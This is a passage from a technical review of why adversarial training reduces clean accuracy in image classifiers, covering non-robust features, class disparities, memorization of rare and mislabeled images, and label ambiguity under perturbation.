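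Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). When p is 0.95, that limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from two groups of examples that look the same. Both have a strong feature of −1 and weak features that lean positive. The first group is the 5% of positive examples whose strong feature is misleading, seen without an attack. The second is the 95% of negative examples whose strong feature is correct, seen after an attacker has reversed their weak features. A classifier can't tell the groups apart, so it loses 19 points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it gains by classifying the first group correctly. Unlimited training data would not help, because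 the overlap is a property of the distribution.

### Evidence from real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in real datasets. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

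$$\mathbb E\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad \mathbb E\,\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

In one experiment, they trained a new network on images that look mislabeled. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled it as that class. For example, a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labeled a cat. The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and the 10% expected from guessing.

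In this random version, the visible features can carry a little information about the new label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version that chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. The visible features now consistently indicated the wrong class, but the new network reached 43.7% accuracy. The perturbations must have carried patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

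Some adversarial examples don't rely on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite perturbations constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that fool one network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's parameters. They weaken the claim that features explain all adversarial examples, but this explanation of the accuracy loss requires only that some useful features are fragile. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more relevant doubt about how useful these noise-like patterns are. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. If they are of little use, giving them up should reduce accuracy only slightly.

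A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes closer to measuring that loss of accuracy. They built a new version of each training image by starting from an unrelated image and altering it until it produced much the same response as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The new image kept the original's label. Patterns that did not affect this layer came from the unrelated image, so they no longer predicted the label. As a control, they did the same with a standard network. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, with robust accuracy for perturbations of overall length 0.5 (pixel values run from 0 to 1).

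| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | Standard | 95.25% | 0.0% |
| Originals | Adversarial | 90.83% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the adversarially trained network's features | Standard | 85.40% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network's features | Standard | 87.68% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust features gave some robustness without any attack during training, but clean accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Accuracy also fell by 7.6 points with the control images, which were meant to keep everything the standard network used. Most of the 9.9-point loss may therefore come from rebuilding the images, and only about two points from the choice of features. The experiment is much better evidence that fragile features cause vulnerability than that removing them explains the whole accuracy cost.

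Tsipras and colleagues found more direct signs of networks giving up features. For a linear classifier, a feature helps under attack roughly when its average agreement with the label exceeds the attack radius ε. They trained one linear classifier normally and another adversarially to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the most predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels then raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

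A larger radius puts more features below this threshold, so accuracy should fall further as the radius grows. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues found the same steady fall as Lee and colleagues, from 92.2% clean accuracy after standard training to 79.6% at a radius of 8/255. On MNIST, a radius of 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1 did not reduce accuracy, presumably because the strokes of a digit survive such a change, and a radius of 0.3 reduced it by about two points. These results support the feature view only weakly, because most explanations of the accuracy loss predict that it grows with the radius.

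Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. This is what we would expect if a standard network cannot learn the weak features from a small sample, but becomes more accurate than an adversarially trained one once it has enough images to learn them.

### When robustness costs nothing

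Giving up fragile features doesn't always lower accuracy. In the model with one strong feature, accuracy doesn't fall if that feature always matches the label. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a pair of classes for which standard training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Networks lose accuracy only on images that can't be classified from the robust features alone.

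The disagreement is about how accurately real photographs can be classified from robust features alone. People recognize photographs without being fooled by tiny perturbations, which suggests that robust features are enough. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks also use patterns that people ignore. Images of different classes in datasets such as CIFAR-10 are also much further apart than the usual perturbation radius, so an accurate and robust classifier should exist in principle. Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if one does, a network that relies on fragile features will lose some accuracy when it can no longer use them.

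### A direction and a norm

In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) worked out which classes lose accuracy in a case with two classes, whose features follow normal distributions with different means but the same spread. They compared the best possible linear classifier for clean images with the best possible one under attack, and tested both on clean images.

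In one worked example, the first class has 4 robust features with a mean of 1 and 48 non-robust features with a mean of 0.5. In the second class, the means are −1 and −0.5. All the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.75. In the first class, the attacker can therefore lower a robust feature's mean only to 0.25, still on the correct side of zero, but can lower a non-robust feature's mean to −0.25.

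A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. When the classes are equally common, the sign of the score decides the class. We can scale the weights so that the score has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The standard classifier uses every feature and gives each robust feature twice the weight of the others, which puts the average scores of the two classes at 4 and −4. The robust classifier uses only the four robust features, which puts the averages at 2 and −2.

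An error on a clean image now requires a score two standard deviations from its class average instead of four. The error rate rises from about 0.003% to 2.3% in both classes. Hu and colleagues call this a change of direction because the robust classifier compares the classes along a line in feature space on which they are less well separated. They proved that for two equally common classes of this type, robustness lowers clean accuracy in both classes whenever the direction changes.

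The direction does not always change. If every feature in the example had the same mean, the attacker would weaken all of them equally and the best weights would stay the same. Limiting the overall length of the perturbation, instead of the change to each feature, would also leave the direction unchanged in this example. Real networks lose clean accuracy under a limit on overall length, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, so real features must be less regular than those in the example.

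Unequal class sizes have a separate effect. When one class is R times as common as the other, a classifier can reduce its total errors by moving the cutoff toward the rare class, because a borderline image more likely belongs to the common one. With this adjustment, the formula of Hu and colleagues amounts to

$$\text{error}=\Phi\!\left(-D\pm\frac{\ln R}{N}\right)$$

where the plus sign applies to the rare class and the minus sign to the common class. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. D is the distance from zero to each class's average clean score, and N is the gap between the two average scores that the classifier has to allow for. The best standard classifier allows for the full clean gap, which is 8. The best robust classifier assumes an attack that reduces the averages to 0.5 and −0.5, so its N is only 1. Hu and colleagues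 call this second effect a shrinking norm.

Suppose one class is e² (about 7.4) times as common as the other, so the natural logarithm of R is 2. The standard classifier moves its cutoff by 2/8, or 0.25, which hardly matters when the averages are at 4 and −4. The robust classifier moves its cutoff by 2/1, or 2, which puts the cutoff at the rare class's average clean score, so it gets half of that class wrong.

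| Class sizes | Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 7.4 to 1 | Rare | 0.009% | 50% |
| 7.4 to 1 | Common | 0.001% | 0.003% |

The robust classifier sets its cutoff for attacked images, whose classes overlap heavily, and this lowers accuracy on the rare class even on unattacked images. The effect depends on the shape of the distributions. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with Cauchy distributions, which produce extreme values far more often than normal ones. In that case, if one class is common enough, both the standard and the robust classifier assign every example to it, so robustness can't widen the accuracy gap between the classes. With well-separated classes and a milder imbalance, robustness even narrows the gap.

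### Cats, dogs and other pairs

Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on pairs of classes from real datasets, with training images split equally between the two classes or in ratios of 2, 5 and 10 to 1. They used linear classifiers to separate 1s from 7s on MNIST and T-shirts from trousers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They used an 18-layer ResNet to separate cars from edible fruit on ImageNet. They averaged every result over five runs.

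These three pairs behaved much as the model predicts. With equal numbers of T-shirts and trousers, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on both and changed the gap between them by at most three points. In one of the MNIST settings, it lowered accuracy on one digit from 99% to 96% when the two digits were equally common, and from 97% to 88% when that digit was a tenth as common as the other. Accuracy on the common digit stayed at about 100%. On ImageNet, adversarial training at the largest radii widened the gap by 4 to 8 points when one class was twice as common as the other, and by 45 to 50 points when it was ten times as common.

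The results for cats and dogs did not fit the model of Hu and colleagues. With equal numbers of images, a small two-layer network classified 71% of one class and 74% of the other correctly after standard training. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy by 12 to 21 points in five of the six settings. It also left a gap of at least 10 points between the classes in five of the six, and in the most extreme case accuracy was 19% on one class and 85% on the other. Hu and colleagues suggest that cats are harder to learn than dogs, a difference their model cannot represent because it gives both classes the same spread.

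With unequal class sizes, the gap mostly stopped growing because the standard network's accuracy on the rare class was already very low, at 5% with a ratio of 5 to 1 and zero with 10 to 1. Hu and colleagues attribute this to extreme values, as in the Cauchy case, since a larger share of CIFAR-10 images lie far from their class average. A deeper network raised accuracy on the rare class from zero to 23%, so network size probably explains part of the result, although Hu and colleagues reject the possibility that the network was too small.

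### Where robust features are scarce

Shrinking norms can't explain the class gap on CIFAR-10, because its ten classes are equally common. The change of direction predicts an equal loss of accuracy for two equally common classes that differ only in their means. The feature view can therefore explain the gap only if some classes have fewer robust features than others.

Such a shortage would make a large difference even with equal standard accuracy. The table below shows a new calculation that varies the mix of features in Hu and colleagues' example while keeping the standard classifier's error constant.

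| Robust features | Non-robust features | Clean error, standard | Clean error, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 48 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 60 | 0.003% | 15.9% |

This could explain why deer lose so much more accuracy than horses, which scaling all errors equally could not. If we apply the formula to their error rates before and after adversarial training, robust features supply about 28% of the squared separation between deer and other classes, and about 63% for horses. These percentages are only illustrative, because they come from applying a two-class model to a ten-class problem. A theoretical model from 2026 applies the same idea to single images by assuming that hard images lack robust features.

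A shortage of robust features can explain any pattern of accuracy losses if we infer the shortage from those losses. To test the explanation, we need a separate way to measure the features available to each class.

Benz and colleagues came close to testing this view directly. Following the approach of Ilyas and colleagues, they used a standard network to generate images containing mainly non-robust features, and an adversarially trained network to generate images containing mainly robust ones. They trained a ResNet18 on each set and compared how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average. Because class gaps appeared with both sets, they concluded that the robustness of the features has no significant influence on which classes are weak.

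This result counts against the simplest form of the feature view. If cats lacked only robust features, a network trained on non-robust features should have no particular trouble with them. The result fits better with the paper's own explanation, that some classes resemble each other, because cats would then be hard to tell from dogs whichever features a network used.

However, the test identifies which classes are weak but doesn't measure how much accuracy each class loses. Cosine similarity, which Benz and colleagues use to compare networks, ignores the size of the accuracy gaps between classes, which adversarial training roughly triples on CIFAR-10. A more direct test would compare each class's accuracy on the two sets. If the feature view is right about deer and horses, they should be about equally easy to classify with the standard network's features, and deer should be much harder with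 the robust ones.

Even a clear difference there would need careful interpretation, because the generated images depend on the network that produced them. An adversarially trained network already confuses many deer with other animals, so images built from its features may reproduce that confusion even if the original photographs contain robust features that the network never learned.

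## The view that rare and mislabeled images go unlearned

Another explanation for the accuracy loss is that adversarially trained networks fail to learn particular training images, whereas the feature view attributes the loss to patterns that many images share. A standard network learns nearly every image it trains on, including rare subtypes and mislabeled images. If an adversarially trained network leaves such images unlearned, it will also misclassify test images that resemble the rare ones. This explanation is easier to test than the feature view because researchers can use memorization scores from standard training to identify these images independently of adversarial training.

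### Why memorizing a single image can help

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subtypes. Bird photographs, for example, differ in species, viewpoint and setting. A few combinations are common and many are rare, so many subtypes will appear only once in a training set.

Suppose a training set of n images includes one cat unlike all the others. Its subtype may be so rare that nothing similar will ever appear in a test set. Or the subtype may make up about 1/n of all images, so we would expect about one in the training set and about one in every n new images. The image could also be a mislabeled dog. The learner can't tell which of these is true from a single example. Memorizing a useless outlier barely reduces accuracy, while failing to memorize an example of a rare subtype reduces accuracy on other images of that subtype. To get the highest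 accuracy, a learner should therefore memorize one-off images even though some are worthless.

Feldman put a price on not doing so. In his simplest model, the expected test error of a learning algorithm A satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\ \ge\ \mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E\,[\text{one-off training examples that }A\text{ gets wrong}],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

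Here opt is the lowest error any algorithm can achieve, and α is the frequency of a subtype, averaged over the frequencies that subtypes may have. The quantity τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that appeared exactly once among n examples. It is close to 1/n when many subtypes have frequencies around 1/n, and negligible when none do.

In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are one-offs, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, because it has to guess on subtypes it never saw. A learner that fits none of the one-offs has an error rate about 7 points higher. This gap is similar to the accuracy that adversarial training loses on CIFAR-10, but Feldman chose the frequencies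 as an illustration and did not measure them on photographs.

Memorizing a wrong label can do harm when the image belongs to a common subtype, because the other examples show the correct label. Memorization helps only if the image is the only example of its subtype and its listed label is still the best guess. Researchers may be able to separate rare images from outliers after training. Li and colleagues describe a diagnostic in which valid rare images lose less accuracy under attack than outliers do, and vary less from one trained model to another.

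The survey *SoK* (2023) points out that some memorized images have no significant effect on any test image. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization also helps a model combine rare features, so the benefit may extend beyond test images that closely resemble the memorized ones.

Feldman concludes that anything that limits memorization will lower accuracy, especially on rare subgroups. He applies this to network compression and private training, both of which reduced accuracy unevenly in the experiments described earlier. Adversarial training would have the same effect if it also limits memorization.

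### How a wrong label makes nearby images vulnerable

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason why learning mislabeled images might make a network easier to attack. Suppose a network has learned to call one dog photograph a cat. An attacker can then take a correctly classified dog image close to that photograph and move it toward the photograph until the network calls it a cat too.

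Their first theorem gives conditions under which a few wrong labels make a large share of all images vulnerable. Suppose that a limited number of small balls in image space together contain a share c₁ of all images, that no ball is nearly empty, and that all the images in a ball have the same true label. Suppose each training label has a small chance η of being wrong. Given enough training images, any classifier that fits every training label will almost certainly have a robust error of at least c₁ against perturbations as large as the diameter of a ball.

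The proof starts with K balls, each containing at least a share c₂/K of all images. The probability that a random training image is mislabeled and falls in a given ball is at least c₂η/K. The probability that the ball contains no mislabeled image among m training images is therefore at most exp(−c₂ηm/K). Once m reaches (K/ηc₂)·ln(K/δ), that probability is at most δ/K for each ball, so with probability at least 1 − δ every ball contains a mislabeled training image. Any two points in a ball are at most its diameter apart, so an attacker can move any image in the ball onto the mislabeled one, where the classifier gives the wrong answer.

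For example, suppose 100 balls each contain 1% of all images, and 1% of labels are wrong. About 76,000 training images are enough to give a 95% chance that every ball contains a mislabeled one. A classifier that fits all these errors could still be right about every unperturbed image except the 760 or so mislabeled ones, but it would fail on every image under attack.

Sanyal and colleagues saw this contrast in standard networks. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one 0 and one 1 from MNIST, then flipped some of the labels. In some settings, networks that fitted the flipped labels had almost no clean error but a much higher robust error. Most successful adversarial examples were close to mislabeled training examples in the network's internal representation. The networks also learned the flipped labels late, and were much harder to fool before they did. The published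 version (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) added three types of network trained on CIFAR-10, and again robust error rose steeply with the share of wrong labels while clean error rose slowly.

The theorem applies poorly to photographs at the usual radius. For a perturbation of 8/255, two images in the same ball can't differ by more than 8/255 in any colour value, and two different photographs almost never match that closely. Covering much of CIFAR-10 would take an enormous number of balls, so the theorem would require far more training images than exist. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that networks are much more vulnerable in practice than memorized wrong labels alone would make them.

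The theorem also doesn't cover rare images with correct labels. Memorizing an unusual cat image makes other images vulnerable only if some of them belong to another class and lie close to the cat image. Sanyal and colleagues extend the argument to rare images by relying on Feldman's point that training cannot distinguish rare images from mislabeled ones.

### Evidence that rare images go unlearned

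Their clearest demonstration uses artificial data with no wrong labels. They scattered points evenly inside non-overlapping circles of different sizes, so small circles held few points, and gave each circle one of two labels. Standard training classified every circle correctly, but its decision boundary ran very close to many of them. Adversarial training left wide margins around the large circles and misclassified the small ones.

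Sanyal and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 training images that a standard network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one did not. These images had higher memorization scores, as calculated by Feldman and Zhang, than the rest of their class. In the published version, they also found that the test images the adversarially trained network misclassified depended more than average on particular training images.

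Neither comparison is circular, but both compare whole distributions, so they don't show how many of the lost images are rare. The same result could also have a simpler explanation, because images that a standard network gets right only because it trained on them may be among the first that any weakened network loses.

Sanyal and colleagues also present pairs of very similar images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that a standard network classified correctly and an adversarially trained network misclassified. For each misclassified test image, they looked through the ten misclassified training images with the most influence on it and chose by eye the ones that looked similar. The pairs illustrate the proposed mechanism well but can't show how common it is. They also don't show that learning the training image would have led the network to classify the test image correctly.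 Other experiments have found adversarially trained networks that do fit atypical images.

If overlooked subtypes are part of the problem, labeling them should help. Sanyal and colleagues trained a standard network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and added up its outputs within each of the dataset's 20 groups of classes. This network was more robust than one trained directly on the 20 groups, at every radius they tried. The result suggests that better representations could reduce the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, though the comparison covers only robustness.

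### Most wrong labels are learned after all

The evidence that wrong labels go unlearned is weaker than it seems. Sanyal and colleagues found several plainly mislabeled training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 that standard networks had fitted but networks trained with PGD or TRADES had not. However, they found these images by inspecting the robust networks' training errors by hand, so they would have missed any wrong labels that those networks had learned.

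They also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images. A standard network fitted every label. A network adversarially trained with a radius of 0.3 misclassified only 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

But about 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images had random labels, and the adversarially trained network reproduced roughly 8,000 of these labels. About one random label in ten is correct by chance, which leaves around 8,100 wrong labels. The network learned about 7,100 of those, or 88%.

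The published version gives the same numbers, although it calls the 994 images mislabeled instead of randomized. According to the preprint's heading for this experiment, robust training avoids memorizing "(some)" label noise. The published heading omits "(some)", but the preprint's wording fits the result better. Wrong labels were much harder for the network to learn than correct ones, but it still learned nearly nine in ten of them. MNIST is an easy dataset, so a network may have more spare capacity to learn wrong labels there than on CIFAR-10.

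In some settings, adversarial training can even fit every wrong label at almost no cost. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved this for two classes in which each example has the form x = yμ + ξ. The signal μ has opposite signs in the two classes, ξ is random noise in d dimensions, and up to a share η of the labels are wrong. With enough training, the clean error of an adversarially trained linear classifier is at most

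$$\eta+\exp\!\left(-C'\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2-4\epsilon\|\mu\|_q}{(C''+\epsilon)\sqrt d}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where C′ and C″ are constants and ‖μ‖_q measures the size of the signal in a way that depends on the kind of perturbation allowed. The first term reflects the wrong labels in the test data. The second term shrinks toward zero if the signal is strong enough and the perturbation radius ε is moderate. A slightly weaker bound holds for robust error.

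The result depends on having far more dimensions than examples. The noise in any two examples is then almost perpendicular, so a classifier can use the noise in a mislabeled example to fit its wrong label with little effect on its answers elsewhere. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with 50 training examples, about 10% of them mislabeled, and training error was zero in every run. With a strong enough signal, both clean and robust error fell toward 10% as the number of dimensions grew, but with a weaker signal they eventually rose. Small neural networks showed similar trends.

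CIFAR-10 doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem requires images packed closely around the mislabeled ones. Chen and colleagues' theorem requires more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. For 50,000 images, that means over 2.5 billion dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values. Chen and colleagues also note that on real images, unlike in their model, overfitting during adversarial training has been found to reduce robustness. Still, their proof shows that a model can sometimes learn wrong labels and remain robust, depending on how the data are arranged.

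### How much of the cost wrong labels can explain

A network can leave wrong labels unlearned without losing clean accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues proved this with points on a line, each close to a whole number. A point's true label depends on whether certain binary digits of that whole number have an odd sum. A classifier limited to rules of this type cannot fit randomly flipped labels, and it makes no errors on clean test points or on points attacked with perturbations below 1/4. A classifier built from intervals can fit every flipped label by treating each mislabeled point as a separate exception. It also makes no clean errors, but its robust error is at least 10%.

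Wrong labels in the test set can make an adversarially trained network look worse than it is. If the same kind of labeling mistake occurs in both the training and test sets, a standard network may repeat it and be marked correct, while an adversarially trained network that gives the true label would be marked wrong.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated how common label errors are. They used a trained network to flag images whose listed label looked doubtful, then showed each image to five online workers. They counted the label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The last column gives the number of images for which a majority chose the network's alternative label.

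| Test set | Images flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of test set | Clear alternative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

The 54 label errors in CIFAR-10 could add at most 0.54 points to the accuracy loss, and only if the standard network matched all of the wrong labels and the adversarially trained network matched none. The PreAct-ResNet18 that Xu and colleagues trained lost 10.4 points, so these errors explain at most about 5% of its loss. On CIFAR-100, known label errors could account for up to 30% of the roughly 20 points that Ahn's network lost.

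These limits are not strict, because Northcutt and colleagues checked only the flagged images and the true number of errors may be higher. Their method flags images for which a network prefers a different label, so it may miss the errors that matter most here, which are the ones standard networks repeat. For the same reason, standard networks probably already get many of the 54 known errors "wrong", and those images add nothing to the accuracy lost. But CIFAR-10 would need nearly ten times as many label errors as the 54 found to explain half of the 10.4 points.

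Northcutt and colleagues did find that larger networks agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, which gave them undeserved credit, and did worse when scored against the corrected labels. Their comparison was between standard networks of different sizes, but scoring standard and adversarially trained networks on corrected labels would show directly how much of the accuracy loss from adversarial training is due to such undeserved credit.

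Label errors explain the gaps between classes even less well. After adversarial training, the PreAct-ResNet18 misclassified 235 more test cats than before. Even if all 54 known errors were cats, they would cover less than a quarter of that increase. The network also misclassified 147 more deer but only 46 more horses, a difference of 101, which is nearly twice the number of known errors. The workers reached no majority on 32 of the 54 images, so many of them may be ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

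### How much of the cost rare images can explain

Only a small share of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, so the explanation depends on rare images with correct labels. Sanyal and colleagues measured clean accuracy on both training and test images for ResNet-50 networks trained at different radii, where the radius limits the overall length of the perturbation. The published version identifies the dataset as CIFAR-10.

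| Radius | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Fall in training accuracy (points) | Fall in test accuracy (points) | Gap between training and test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 99.98% | 95.25% | – | – | 4.73 |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 2.75 | 2.48 | 4.46 |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 13.95 | 13.63 | 4.41 |

Training and test accuracy fell by almost the same amount. The adversarially trained networks did worse on new images largely because they had failed to learn images of the same kinds in training. The explanation predicts this, but a network that had learned less about every kind of image would produce the same figures.

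The amount of memorization in standard training helps distinguish these possibilities. Feldman showed that the average memorization score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. For the standard network, that gap is 4.73 points, so the scores should average about 0.047 and add up to about 2,400 over the 50,000 training images. The calculations that follow are new, and they are rough because they apply Feldman's result to single networks.

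At a radius of 1.0, the adversarially trained network misclassified about 7,000 training images. Memorization scores are rarely negative, so even if these images accounted for all the memorization in the dataset, their average score could not be much above 0.34. Standard networks that had never trained on them would still classify about two thirds of them correctly. Most of the loss at this radius must therefore come from images that a standard network can classify with little memorization. At a radius of 0.25, only about 1,400 training images went unlearned, and all of them could be images that standard networks memorize.

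Mislabeled training images account for little of either number. If the training set has the same rate of label errors that Northcutt and colleagues found in the test set, it contains about 270 mislabeled images.

The nearly constant gap between training and test accuracy also suggests that one-off images account for only part of the lost accuracy. In Feldman's example, leaving every one-off unlearned would reduce training accuracy about twice as much as test accuracy, because many one-offs have no counterpart in the test set. The gap would shrink by about half, but in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments it shrank by only 0.3 points. The images that adversarial training leaves unlearned therefore seem to belong to kinds that are about equally common in both sets.

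Feldman's result also applies to each class separately. Standard training fits almost every training image, so a class's average memorization score is close to its test error. For the network that Xu and colleagues trained, this puts the average score at about 0.11 for cats and 0.02 for cars. If adversarial training leaves a similar share of each class's memorized images unlearned, classes should lose accuracy roughly in proportion to their original error. This is the equal scaling that described most of the gap between classes on CIFAR-10, and rare images would explain it.

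The average scores still don't explain why deer lost about three times as much accuracy as horses. The scores would be about 0.06 for deer and 0.05 for horses, so the two classes should lose similar amounts. Rare images could explain the difference only if unlearned deer had many more counterparts in the test set than unlearned horses. One could check this directly by using Feldman and Zhang's influence scores to count how many test images of each animal depend on a memorized training image.

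## The view that ambiguous images cannot keep one label under perturbation

Some CIFAR-10 photographs could pass for either of two classes. For example, a blurred brown animal seen from behind may be labeled "cat", although a few small changes would make most people call it a dog. Adversarial training makes such changes, up to the permitted radius, and trains the network to keep classifying the image as "cat". If the changed image looks more like a dog, the network learns to associate dog-like features with the label "cat" and may start to classify ordinary dogs as cats.

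On this view, clean accuracy falls because some perturbed images have the wrong training label and the model learns from them. The drop in accuracy should grow with the perturbation radius and occur mostly in classes that resemble each other. Removing hard images from the training set should raise clean accuracy, and so should softening their labels or perturbing them less. If adversarial training merely failed to learn these images, as in the previous explanation, removing them would probably change little.

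### Whether the right label changes

An attack on a standard network within the usual radius typically adds what looks like faint noise, and a cat still looks like a cat. An adversarially trained network resists that kind of noise, so a successful attack on it has to alter features that people also use.

The most direct evidence comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which reports a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. People also failed to classify many of the perturbed images that this network misclassified. The paper calls such images invalid, because the original label no longer fits what they show. Some of them may have been hard for people even before the attack, and they are test images, whereas the view concerns training images. A count by class would show whether attacks make images of deer invalid more often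 than images of horses.

In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues ranked training images by learning stability and used them to attack an adversarially trained network at a radius of 16/255. The least stable images took on visible characteristics of the class the network now predicted, while the most stable images still looked like their own class. Because 16/255 is twice the usual training radius, they infer only that the images used in training might be marginal cases.

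One objection is that no permitted perturbation can turn a CIFAR-10 training photograph of a cat into any of the dataset's photographs of dogs, because photographs from different classes lie much further apart than the usual perturbation radius. But an image can stop looking like a cat long before it matches a particular photograph of a dog, so the objection limits the view but does not refute it.

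### Labels that no longer fit

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) formalized this idea as a theorem in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They treat an image's true label as a set of probabilities instead of a single answer. For example, a clean image might be a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, while its perturbed version might have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Adversarial training gives the perturbed image the clean image's label even though the probabilities have changed.

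They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of labels. In the example it is 0.3. The average mismatch over a training set, minus a small allowance for chance, is a lower limit on the share of labels that count as wrong. For an attack that follows the gradient of the true probabilities, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ this share satisfies

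$$\text{share}\ \ge\ \frac{c\,a}{2L}\,\varepsilon\;-\;\frac{C}{4}\,\varepsilon^2\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here a is the ambiguity of the clean images, defined as one minus the average true probability of their labels. L limits how fast the label's probability can change as the image changes, c and C are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within the radius, and N is the number of training images. At small radii the first term matters most, so the guaranteed noise grows with both the radius and the ambiguity. The second term outgrows the first as the radius increases, so the theorem guarantees no noise at large radii.

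Here, a label counts as "wrong" if it differs from one drawn at random from the image's true class probabilities. In an example from the paper, every clean image certainly belongs to its class, and the attack lowers the probability of that class to 90%. Dong and colleagues count this as 10% label noise, because a tenth of the labels would differ from such a draw. The original label is still the best single answer for every image, so a network that gives it is overconfident but makes no avoidable mistakes. Clean accuracy suffers only if the attack makes another class more likely than the original, or if fitting overconfident labels disturbs what the network learns about other images.

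The theorem also assumes an attack on the true probabilities, while a real attack targets a network's predictions. The difference is crucial, because adversarial examples are a problem precisely when the prediction changes and the truth does not. Dong and colleagues therefore prove that an adversarially trained network's predictions come close to the true probabilities. Their limit on the remaining error includes the term

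$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,M\,K}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where K is the number of classes, κ is a constant of at least 1, and M is the number of balls, each at least as wide as the perturbation radius, needed to cover all the training images. CIFAR-10 photographs are so far apart that balls of radius 8/255 would number almost as many as the images. With ten classes the term is then above 1.8, but total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the limit is empty. Larger balls shrink this term but enlarge another that grows with their radius. For photographs, the claim that attacks on a robust network shift the true label rests on inspection and experiment more than on the proof.

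In one experiment, Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to perturb each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran standard training on the fixed results. At a radius of 16/255, twice the usual size, test error fell and later rose again, as it does when a network fits noisy labels. Test error did not rise again when they trained on the original images or added random noise, even at a radius of 80/255. The adversarial perturbations therefore conflict with the labels, at least at 16/255.

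The paper is mainly about robust overfitting rather than the loss of clean accuracy. In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training while training accuracy is still rising. It disappears when the radius is small or the training images are unambiguous, as the theorem would suggest.

### One radius for every image

A related argument is that adversarial training can push the decision boundary too far from ambiguous images. Suppose the best boundary between cats and dogs passes 3/255 from an ambiguous dog image, a distance called the image's margin. Adversarial training at 8/255 requires the network to label every image within 8/255 of that one as a dog, which moves the boundary 5/255 too far into the cat side. The network then mislabels any clean cat image in that strip.

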